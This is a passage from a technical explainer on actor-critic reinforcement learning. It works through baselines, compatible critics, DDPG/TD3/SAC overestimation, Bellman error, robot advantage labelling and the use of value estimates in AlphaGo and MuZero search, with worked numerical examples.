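The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted. This is the policy gradient theorem. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved it for actors of any differentiable form in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000). A change in θ also changes how often the agent visits each state, but the agent doesn't need to calculate that change to use the formula.

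### A wrong baseline

Now subtract a baseline b(s) from every action value in a state. The gradient changes by

−Σ b(s) ∂π(a|s)/∂θ = −b(s) × ∂/∂θ Σ π(a|s) = 0

The result is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant has zero slope. The baseline can be any number, as long as it is the same for every action in the state.

Suppose two equally likely actions pay 1 and 0, and the actor is the preference agent from the lever task, whose rule for turning preferences into probabilities is called a softmax. For the first action's preference, the slope of ln π is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 when the agent takes that action and −0.5 when it takes the other. Multiplying the slope by the payoff minus the baseline gives the update:

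| Baseline | Update after the first action | Update after the second action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.25 | (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 5 | (1 − 5) × 0.5 = −2 | (0 − 5) × (−0.5) = +2.5 | +0.25 |

The correct state value is 0.5, and with that baseline every update is the same. A baseline of 5 makes half of the updates point the wrong way but leaves their average unchanged. It also makes the updates noisier. Each one lies 2.25 above or below the average, so if the preferences stayed fixed, the agent would need over 300 tries before the average update was twice its standard error.

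Noise can still do lasting damage to an individual agent. With a baseline of −5 and a learning rate of 1, the average update is again +0.25. But if the agent takes the worse action first, its preference for that action rises by 2.5 and its preference for the better action falls by 2.5. The probability of the better action then drops from 50% to 0.7%, and each further choice of the worse action lowers it more. A small learning rate makes this much less likely, because the agent tries both actions many times before its probabilities change much.

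This result did not fully apply to the 1983 actor, because its updates ignored how probable each push was. Suppose the actor pushes right 80% of the time in some box, both pushes are equally good, and the critic's estimate for that box is too low by 1. Either push then produces an error of +1. Ignoring the traces and the learning rate, the weight rises by 1 after a push to the right and falls by 1 after a push to the left, so its average change is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. The actor becomes more likely to push right, even though that push is no better. The policy gradient scales each update by the slope of ln π, which is +0.2 for the common push and −0.8 for the rare one, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

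### A wrong estimate of the next state

The payoffs in the last example were real, and only the baseline was wrong. Under bootstrapping, the critic's estimate replaces the later rewards themselves. Suppose the two actions pay nothing immediately but lead to states that are truly worth 1 and 0, and the critic has these two values swapped. The estimate for the starting state is correct at 0.5, and there is no discounting. The first action now produces a TD error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the second an error of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The updates to the first action's preference are

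(−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25 and (+0.5) × (−0.5) = −0.25

The average is −0.25, so the actor learns to take the worse action. More practice with the same critic makes the actor more likely to choose that action, and a better baseline doesn't help.

The TD error uses the critic's estimate for the new state in place of future rewards and its estimate for the old state as the baseline, so each state's estimate serves in both roles. Suppose the estimate for one state is too high by 0.3, with γ = 0.9. An action that leads into this state receives 0.27 too much credit, which favours it over the alternatives. Whichever action the agent takes to leave the state receives 0.3 too little credit, but under the policy gradient this has no effect on average.

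The critic usually keeps learning, so if it has swapped the values of two states, the error need not last. When the agent reaches the state worth 1 and collects its reward, the critic raises its estimate of that state. Barto compares bootstrapping to the blind being led by the slightly less blind, since each target includes one real reward that the old estimate lacked. But while the values are swapped, the actor learns to avoid the better state, and the less often the agent visits it, the more slowly the critic corrects its estimate.

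Because of this difference, Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for estimates that an agent uses for bootstrapping. In their 2018 textbook, quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, they say that REINFORCE with a learned baseline is not an actor-critic method, because only bootstrapping introduces bias and makes the final result depend on the quality of the estimates. The 1983 system has a critic even in this narrow sense.

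Because the critic trained the actor, the accuracy of its estimates mattered, and in a simulation we could check them against Monte Carlo estimates. The starting situations chosen within a box would affect the Monte Carlo estimate, because a pole leaning by 5 degrees is usually closer to falling than one leaning by 2. The fairest test would sample situations in that box as often as they occur when the controller is running.

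### How a wrong critic can give the exact gradient

A critic can also train an actor by estimating action values instead of state values. These estimates replace the true action values in the policy gradient formula. Errors in them usually distort the gradient, but Sutton and colleagues proved that a certain kind of critic gives the exact gradient even when most of its action values are wrong. They call this compatible function approximation, and it has two conditions.

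The first condition is that the critic's estimate for an action is a weighted sum of the slopes of ln π(a|s), with one weight for each adjustable number in the actor. The second is that the weights minimize the average squared difference between the estimates and the true action values, counting states and actions in proportion to how often the current policy produces them (with later visits discounted, as in d(s)).

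Suppose an actor can't tell two states, A and B, apart, so it has the same preference for going left in both. The agent visits the two states equally often and currently goes left half the time. Going left is better than going right by 1 in A but worse by 0.4 in B. The slope of ln π is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, so a compatible critic must give left the same value in both states and right the negative of that value. The best fit is 0.15 for left and −0.15 for right.

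| | True value | Compatible critic | Nearly correct critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| A, right | 0 | −0.15 | 0.7 |
| B, left | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B, right | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| **Average update to the preference for left** | +0.075 | +0.075 | −0.0125 |

The compatible critic gets all four values wrong and wrongly ranks left above right in state B, but its average update is exactly right. The other critic gets three values right, ranks the actions correctly in both states, and has less than half the total squared error. However, it underestimates the difference in value between the two actions in state A, so it moves the shared preference in the wrong direction.

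The proof uses the fact that the errors left by the best least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the quantities used to make the fit. Here those quantities are the slopes of ln π. The gradient is the average of the action values multiplied by the same slopes, so the errors add nothing to it.

The critic's errors affect the gradient only if they line up with something the actor can change. The actor in the example cannot go left in A and right in B, so errors about B do no harm as long as the critic's estimates correctly balance what the agent gains in one state against what it loses in the other. An error that depends only on the state is also harmless, because no actor can make all the actions in a state more probable at once. A compatible critic cannot represent such a difference between states. Its estimates average zero in every state, so they are closer to advantages than to action values.

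A critic's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well it will train an actor. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2021), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, apply the same idea to agents that learn a model of their environment. They train the model to reproduce the policy gradient instead of predicting everything as accurately as possible. They point out that a self-driving car deciding whether to stop at a red light doesn't need to predict how the leaves on the trees will move.

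The two conditions are hard to meet in practice. The agent doesn't know the true action values that the critic is supposed to fit, and each change to the actor alters both those values and the slopes. *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 1999) likewise ties the critic's form to the actor's parameters, and has the critic learn on a faster time scale than the actor to keep up with these changes. Its critic uses TD learning, which doesn't generally reach the least-squares fit, so the actor follows the gradient only approximately. *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) proves convergence for four other methods whose critics learn from TD errors.

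### Deleting the critic

Once training is over, erasing all 162 of the critic's numbers from the pole-balancing controller doesn't change the actor's probabilities of pushing left or right. The same is true of any agent that uses its critic only to compute updates, including one with a compatible critic. The lever agent, by contrast, would have no basis for choosing a lever if it lost its stored values.

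Some people conclude that such a critic never guides action, because the actor chooses a push using only a description of the situation and receives neither the reward nor the critic's estimate as input. On this view, the critic helped shape the policy but plays no part in what the agent does now.

The opposite view is that explaining how the policy arose also explains what the agent does. Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, while the electrician's wiring is a structuring cause because it is why pressing the button rings the bell. Similarly, the position of the cart and pole triggers each push. The critic's past estimates are among the structuring causes, and with different estimates the same position might have triggered the opposite push.

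While the 1983 controller was still learning, its critic's estimate could affect action within the same trial. The controller updated its weights at every step, so a negative TD error could immediately change the weight for a box, and the cart might return to that box a second later and receive the opposite push. Learning can also remain useful after the controller has mastered its task. When Selfridge and colleagues made the pole ten times heavier, a trained controller needed only about 20 more failures to reach 10,000 steps again, compared with 86 for one that started from scratch. Without its critic, the controller would have had to adapt using the failure signal alone, and would probably have taken much longer.

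If learning stops permanently and the critic stays in memory, its numbers may still match the true values. But the system no longer uses them, so they are not representations for the system, just as tree rings are not representations for the tree. If an engineer used the numbers to predict when the pole will fall, they would be representations for the engineer.

In many later agents, the critic can't be deleted so cleanly, because the actor and the critic are two outputs of one neural network and share most of its connections. Training the critic changes those shared connections, which changes the features of the situation that the actor can respond to. If an engineer deletes the critic's output after training, those changes remain and still affect what the agent does.

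## Robot controllers that follow the slope of the critic's estimate

The pole-balancing controller had only two pushes to choose from. A robot arm's controller must choose how hard to turn each joint, and each torque can take any value within a range. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, note that even three settings for each of seven joints give 3⁷ = 2,187 combined actions. Comparing stored values for every action, as the lever agent does, soon becomes impractical as joints or settings are added, and three settings per joint are already too coarse for delicate movements.

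Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the action's value. The actor outputs one definite action for each state. Because actions are continuous numbers, the critic's estimate has a slope, the rate at which it rises or falls as the action changes. The actor learns by shifting its action in the direction that raises the estimate. Two later methods, TD3 and SAC, train their actors in much the same way.

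### One step up the slope

Write μ(s) for the action that the actor chooses in state s, and θ for an adjustable number in the actor. The deterministic policy gradient is

∂J/∂θ = Σ d(s) × ∂Q(s,a)/∂a × ∂μ(s)/∂θ

with the slope of Q taken at the action μ(s). As in the general policy gradient, J is the expected return and d(s) counts the discounted visits to each state. The formula comes from *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014). It multiplies two rates: how fast the action value rises with the action, and how fast the action changes with θ.

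Suppose a robot joint is 2 degrees from its target, and the actor sets the torque by multiplying this distance by θ. If θ is 0.5, the torque is 1. Suppose the critic's estimate in this state is 5 − (a − 3)², where a is the torque. At a torque of 1, the estimate is 1 and its slope is 4. Raising θ by a small amount raises the torque by twice that amount, so the gradient of the estimate with respect to θ is 4 × 2 = 8. With a learning rate of 0.01, θ rises to 0.58, the torque to 1.16, and the critic's estimate to about 1.61. DDPG averages such updates over a batch of states.

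The critic learns from TD errors. DDPG stores past steps in a memory, called a replay buffer, and trains on random samples from it. Older versions of the actor took many of these steps, but the target for each one uses the action the current actor would take next, so the critic estimates the value of the current policy. More exactly, the target comes from slowly changing copies of the actor and critic, because training was often unstable without them. The agent also adds noise to its actions during training. Otherwise it would try only one action in each state, and the critic would have little data for estimating the slope.

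The actor uses only the slope of the critic's estimate, so adding 10 to every estimate would leave the actor's next update unchanged, unlike in the pole-balancing controller. The critic's numbers are still estimates of return, and they can be too high or too low. With γ = 0.99, adding 10 changes the TD error on an ordinary step by 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so training slowly pulls the estimates back down.

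Once training ends, the actor works without the critic, as it did in the pole-balancing controller.

### Small errors with steep slopes

An estimate can be close to the true value everywhere and still have the wrong slope. Suppose the critic's error at action a is

e × sin(a/e²)

where e is a small positive number. The error is never larger than e. Its slope is (1/e) × cos(a/e²), which reaches 1/e. With e = 0.1, the estimate is always within 0.1 of the true value, but its slope can be wrong by 10. Making e smaller makes the value error smaller and the slope error larger.

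If the curve in the joint example is the true action value and the critic adds this error to it, the true slope at a torque of 1.03 is about +3.9 and the critic's is about −3.9. The actor would reduce the torque when it should increase it. A critic that overestimates every action's value by exactly 1,000 would still have the right slopes.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (*How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, 2020) prove that the error in the actor's gradient is at most the average error in the critic's slope times a constant that doesn't depend on the critic. They therefore train the critic's slope directly. Their method, MAGE, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to calculate how the TD error changes with the action. Training on this quantity alone tended to get stuck in useless solutions, so MAGE also penalizes the ordinary TD error. MAGE takes about twice as long to train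 as a comparable method that uses the model only to generate extra training data.

The MAGE paper tested how well each kind of critic learns slopes by fixing a randomly initialized actor in a simulated pendulum task and training only the critic. Differentiating the simulator gave the true slope for comparison. The slope of MAGE's critic came steadily closer to the true slope, while the critic trained on ordinary TD errors failed completely to predict it.

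D'Oro and Jaśkowski call it surprising that agents with ordinary TD critics still learn to control robots. The agents may succeed partly because one actor network serves every state, so slope errors that point in different directions in different states partly cancel. The pendulum result also comes from one simple task with a random actor, and critics may learn better slopes as an actor improves.

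Recent work still treats the slope as a weak point. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) trains a DDPG critic on a task with one state and actions from −1 to 1, where jumps in the reward make the critic's slope unstable. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) argues that the shape of the critic's estimates determines how stable the actor is in both TD3 and SAC, and proposes a way to make the slope of those estimates steadier.

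### Why the estimates run high

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. But an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate will tend to pick one with a positive error:

| Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 | Larger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
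| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | **Average** | **+0.5** |

A critic that uses the largest action-value estimate in one state as the target for the previous state will overestimate the previous state's value. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) illustrates this by adding random noise to action values. Targets that used the maximum came out too high, while those that averaged over the policy's actions were hardly affected.

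Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier estimates. If choosing the larger estimate adds 0.5 on average at every step of a task that never ends, and γ is 0.99, the total overestimate B satisfies B = 0.99 × (B + 0.5), which gives B = 49.5.

DDPG's actor keeps moving towards actions with higher estimates, though it doesn't search all actions for the highest. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this can also cause overestimation. They compare the actor's update with the one a perfect critic would have produced. When both updates are small and equal in size, the actor's update raises the critic's estimate at least as much as the other would, but raises the true value no more. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the value of the policy that the perfect critic's update would give, it won't underestimate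 the value of the actor's new policy, and will usually overestimate it.

They then measured the effect on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states while DDPG trained for a million steps. For comparison, they started 1,000 runs from states in the replay buffer, followed the current policy and averaged the discounted returns. This Monte Carlo check is practical because a simulator can start from a stored state. The critic's average estimate was clearly too high on both robots.

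Lillicrap and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2015, using returns from test runs. DDPG's estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, where the agent still learned good policies. The 2018 measurement compares averages, so it shows that the critic is biased but not how wrong it is about any one state. If a critic's estimates were 50 too high in half the states and 50 too low in the rest, the errors would cancel out in the average. The measurement also doesn't show whether the slope of the critic's estimate is accurate.

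In another experiment on Hopper, the critic's estimates settled under a fixed policy, whether or not training used slowly changing copies of the networks. When the actor was learning from the critic, the estimates diverged sharply without the slow copies. The actor contributes to the problem because it shifts toward actions that the critic overrates, and the critic's estimates for those actions then serve as its own training targets.

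### Taking the smaller of two estimates

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) as the remedy. It trains two critics, and the target for both uses the smaller of their estimates of the next action's value.

In the two-action example, suppose critic A picks the action and critic B has independent errors of +1 or −1. Critic A's estimate of the chosen action is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages +0.5. Critic B's estimate of the same action averages 0, because its errors didn't affect the choice. The smaller of the two estimates is +1 only when both are +1, which has a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Otherwise it is −1, so it averages −0.25.

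Using critic B alone would be unbiased here, which is the idea behind an older method, double Q-learning. But real critics train on the same replay buffer and learn from each other's estimates, so their errors aren't independent. Fujimoto and colleagues adapted double Q-learning to actor-critic agents and found that it reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it. Taking the smaller of the two estimates reduced it much further.

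The method is designed to bias estimates downwards. The actor tends to avoid actions that the critic underrates and choose those it overrates, so underestimates are less likely to spread into other estimates. But the agent may miss a good action, as the lever agent did when it stayed with the right-hand lever.

The table gives the average return near the end of training, over ten trials of a million steps each. All three versions include TD3's other changes.

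| How the critic's target is calculated | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Neither | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

Using the smaller estimate made a large difference on three robots but almost none on HalfCheetah, so the harm from overestimation depends on the task.

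Fujimoto and colleagues prove that TD3's two critics converge on each other and on the true optimal values if the values are in a table, the agent tries every action in every state often enough, and the learning rates are suitable. The downward bias exists only while the critics disagree, and further correction would remove it. This counts against the view that a TD3 critic represents a cautious lower estimate, which would make its low numbers correct. Both Shea's and Buckner's accounts can instead treat a low estimate as a useful error about expected return.

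TD3 also updates the actor half as often as the critics, and adds a little noise to the next action when it calculates a target. The noise makes the critic give similar values to similar actions, which should flatten narrow peaks like those of the sine error. But it also means the critic now estimates the value of a slightly noisy version of the actor. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) makes the dependence on the actor explicit by giving the critic a description of the policy as an extra input, so the same critic can output different values for different actors.

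Other recent methods try to choose the amount of caution more carefully. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces overestimation to uncertainty in the critic's targets and lowers those targets by an amount that depends on the variance. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) points out that underestimates also pass backwards through the targets, and uses one adjustable setting to move between pessimistic and optimistic estimates. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) uses a larger group of critics and distinguishes the estimate that trains the actor from those that train the critics. Such an agent may store several estimates for the same action.

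### Consistent but wrong

Monte Carlo checks require a lot of sampling, and a critic's Bellman error is easier to compute. The Bellman error is the average TD error for an action, with the sign reversed, and it measures how far the critic's estimates are from being consistent with each other. It does not directly measure the value error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true value.

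Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that the two can be far apart. The Bellman error depends on the value errors in a simple way:

Bellman error now = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

If a critic's neighbouring estimates are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels when the Bellman error is calculated. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a critic that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. A critic that is randomly too high or too low by 1 has a Bellman error of about the same size, although its estimates are a hundred times more accurate.

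The check is even weaker when data are missing. Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B and never receives any reward, so the true value of both states is 0. If the critic gives A a value of 99 and B a value of 100, and the discount factor is 0.99, the Bellman error on the step from A to B is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. If the data contain no step out of B, the mistake can't be detected from them. A Bellman error of zero guarantees correct values, but only if it is zero at every state and action the policy can reach.

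Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using policies from fully trained TD3 agents. One training method adjusts the critic to minimize the Bellman error directly. Another, called fitted Q-evaluation, holds the target fixed while the critic learns to match it, then updates the target and repeats. The table shows their results on a simulated humanoid, with value error given as a fraction of the average true value. In the noisy data, the robot often took random actions.

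| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimization | From the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | From the policy itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Direct minimization | Very noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Very noisy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, direct minimization had a Bellman error nearly 7,000 times smaller but a value error six times larger. It can adjust both of the estimates that the Bellman error compares, so it can make them agree without making either accurate.

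When a single method trained on data from the policy itself, the two errors were strongly correlated, so a falling Bellman error in one such run is some evidence of progress. But the Bellman error is a poor way to compare critics that learned by different methods.

### When the target includes an entropy bonus

SAC (soft actor-critic) rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. Its actor outputs a range of likely actions instead of one, and the entropy of the policy measures how spread out they are. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, give the critic this target:

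r + γ × (Q(next state, next action) − α ln π(next action))

The temperature α sets the importance of entropy. The term −ln π(next action) is larger for less probable actions, and its average is the entropy. As in TD3, the target uses the smaller of two critics' estimates. The actor follows the slope of these estimates, with a bonus for high entropy. With this method, a small four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours of real-world practice, and could then handle a slope and steps without further training.

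The critic's stored number now estimates the return from the task plus the entropy bonuses from later steps. Suppose a task never ends and never gives any reward, and the agent chooses between two actions by coin toss. The entropy at each step is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the entropy weight α is 0.2, each later step adds a bonus of 0.1386. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the correct value for either action is 0.99 × 0.1386 / 0.01, or about 13.7. All of this value comes from the entropy bonuses, since the expected return from the task is 0.

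We could also count the bonus as part of the reward, since training tries to maximize their sum. The critic then estimates an ordinary expected return, but with a reward that depends on the agent's own probabilities. SAC also adjusts α during training. If α falls to 0.1 in the example, the correct value halves to about 6.9, although neither the environment nor the policy has changed. A fair Monte Carlo check of a SAC critic must therefore add the same bonuses to the returns, with the same α. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the method, notes that its objective reduces to the usual one as α approaches 0.

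The size of the slope also matters more in SAC than in DDPG. If every estimate were ten times too large, a DDPG actor would still move its action in the right direction. But a SAC actor's update balances the slope against an entropy term, so the inflated slope would outweigh that term and the actions would vary too little.

### When the critic stores a distribution

Some critics estimate the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. For the left-hand lever, such a critic should assign a probability of 0.7 to a return of 1 and 0.3 to a return of 0. If it always predicted a return of 0.7, its average would be correct but its distribution would be wrong, because each pull returns either 1 or 0.

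Whether that mistake matters depends on how the agent uses the distribution. If the agent only calculates the average, the remaining detail has no direct effect on its choices, and there is less reason to count it as part of what the critic represents. The shape does have an effect in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), where the method discards the largest values in the target distribution to limit overestimation. This makes the target deliberately pessimistic, as in TD3, and performance drops substantially without it.

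### Labelling good actions for a robot

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Its distributional critic is a separate, smaller network that estimates state values. These estimates determine the label each recorded action receives, and the actor learns from the labelled actions rather than by following the slope of the critic's estimate.

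The reward is −1 for every step before the end of a run, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. Rewards are not discounted, so in a run that is sure to succeed, the value is minus the number of steps remaining. The designers rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0. The critic sorts possible returns into 201 ranges, gives each a probability, and learns from the returns of complete runs. The labels use only the average of this distribution.

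When π∗0.6 practises a particular task, the system calculates an advantage by looking 50 steps ahead. Suppose the critic's estimate is −400 now and −320 fifty steps later. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot made as much progress in 50 steps as the critic predicted for 80. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the action is labelled "Advantage: positive" in the training data. Otherwise it is labelled "Advantage: negative". The actor learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with their labels. The system then supplies the positive label to get good actions from it. Human operators sometimes take over to correct the robot, and their actions receive the positive label whatever the critic's estimate.

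Some of the critic's errors do not change the labels. If the threshold is +20, an advantage of +30 and one of +300 receive the same label. The designers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's practice data count as positive. An error that raised every advantage equally would therefore raise the threshold too and leave the labels unchanged. An error that varies from state to state can do more harm. If the critic mistook a shirt folded with its collar facing down for a correctly folded one, it could label the movements that led to the bad fold as positive.

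Practice with these labels more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 practice runs. The way the actor uses the critic also matters. When Amin and colleagues instead used a training method that gives more weight to actions with higher advantages, as estimated by their critic, the policy folded laundry much more slowly.

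The gains show that the labels were useful, but they don't measure how accurate the critic's estimates are. Amin and colleagues also plot the estimates over individual runs, where the value falls when the robot makes a mistake and rises as it makes progress. Checking a single estimate by Monte Carlo would require crumpling a shirt in exactly the same way hundreds of times. Comparing predicted and actual remaining steps across many new runs would be easier. Those runs would have to come from the same mixture of human demonstrations and older versions of the actor as the critic's training data, because the critic estimates the value of that mixture. A newer, faster actor would finish sooner than predicted even if the critic were accurate about the mixture.

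## Go programs that consult a value estimate before each move

Once trained, the pole-balancing controller could work the same way without its critic, but Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo needs its value estimates during play. Before each move, it estimates the outcomes of many possible continuations and uses these estimates to help choose the move.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. A game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal moves per position (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). No program can examine every continuation, so the paper's program, AlphaGo, looks at likely moves and estimates the result from the positions they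 reach.

### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo's policy network gives each legal move a probability. It learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions, and it got 57% of them right. The value network estimates the expected result of the game from a position, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. A value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. It builds a tree whose branches are possible moves. For each move a from a position s, the tree stores the policy network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a), and the average Q(s,a) of the evaluations those visits led to. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

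Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus, scaled by the constant c, for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there and includes the result in the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

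Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and c is 1. For simplicity, the search looks only one move ahead, so every visit to a move returns the value network's estimate of the position it leads to. That estimate is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, from the player's point of view. The first two simulations go to A. Before the third, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.48. B has no visits, so its Q is 0 and its score is 0.4 × √2 = 0.57. B's score is higher, so the search tries B. The table shows the visits after 100 simulations, and what happens if the estimate for B is higher.

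| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 78 | 22 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 13 | 87 | B |

The policy network is the same in both rows, and no training takes place between them. The changed estimate changes the move immediately.

Unlike the preferences in the lever task, the estimate is also used as an amount, so its size matters. AlphaGo plays each simulated game to the end with a fast, crude policy (a "rollout") and averages the result with the value network's estimate. Its successor AlphaZero has no rollouts, but when its search reaches the end of a game, it uses the real result instead of an estimate. If every estimate were 10 too high from the player's point of view, AlphaZero would choose a probable loss over a certain win.

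Without any evaluations, the search would visit moves roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities and play the most probable one. It would still play respectable Go, since a version of the policy network trained further by self-play won 85% of its games without search against Pachi, then the strongest open-source program.

### Checking the value against finished games

The value network learned from games that this stronger policy network played against itself, so it estimates the expected result when that policy plays both sides. Silver and colleagues ideally wanted the optimal value, the result under perfect play, and used the policy's value as an approximation. Under perfect play every position is already won or lost, so its optimal value is +1 or −1. An estimate of 0.4 is therefore never exactly right for perfect play, though it can be for games between two copies of the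 policy.

Nobody can compute perfect play for the full game of Go, but it is possible for smaller games. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a check against perfect play in the board game awari, where two top programs that people had assumed to be almost perfect played correct moves 82% and 87% of the time.

In practice, researchers can check a Go program's value estimates against the results of finished games. Silver and colleagues first trained their value network on complete games from an online server, but it predicted the results of new games poorly. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result, so the network could do well in training by memorizing games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The error was 0.226 on the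 training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

The first network's estimates correlated more closely with results in the training games than the second network's did. But much of that correlation came from memorizing particular games, which doesn't help in a new one. The second network therefore comes much closer to meeting Shea's condition for a correlation that a system can exploit.

The error of 0.234 is measured against the results of individual games rather than the true values of the positions. In a position that the player wins 70% of the time, the correct value is 0.4, but each game ends at +1 or −1, so even a perfect estimate has an average squared error of 0.84. The error is therefore more useful for comparing estimators. On positions from expert human games, the value network predicted results more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts. It came close to the accuracy of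 rollouts by the stronger policy, with 15,000 times less computation. Those slower rollouts are Monte Carlo estimates of the quantity the network had learned to predict, but both sets of predictions were scored against the results of human games.

AlphaZero uses a single network with a policy output and a value output, and it learns from self-play (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The value output learns to predict the results of these games, in which the search chooses the moves for both sides. The policy output learns to match the search's choices, so value estimates affect play both during the search and through training.

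### A search without a board

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognize when the game has ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a move, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A third takes any hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. The search runs much as it does in AlphaZero, but with hidden states instead of boards.

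Training starts from a position in a recorded game and feeds the model the moves that followed, up to five steps ahead. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the search's choice, the predicted value with the game's final result, and the predicted reward with the reward received. The hidden states are not trained to match the board. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero despite using a smaller network. It also played about as well as a program that had the real rules, even in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training.

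A hidden state may still contain the board. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the board from the hidden state, and the resulting program played slightly better than ordinary MuZero on a 9-by-9 board. But training with the decoder may have caused the hidden states to keep information that ordinary MuZero discards.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a precise sense in which such a model can be right without resembling the environment. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Its Bellman update under a policy is

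updated v(s) = average over actions of [reward + γ × expected v(next state)]

A model is value equivalent to the environment for a chosen set of policies and functions if it gives the same updates as the environment for every policy and function in the set. Grimm argues that this principle underlies MuZero's success. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that older ways of learning a model may spend effort on details irrelevant to the task.

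Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, with no reward on the way and no discounting. A model in which the action always leads to an invented state worth 0.5 gives the same update as the environment, 0.5. If the set also includes a second function that assigns 0.9 to the invented state and 1 and 0 to the real states, the model's update for that function is 0.9 while the environment's is still 0.5, so the two are no longer equivalent. If the set contains every function and every policy, only a model that matches the environment's rewards and transitions is equivalent to it.

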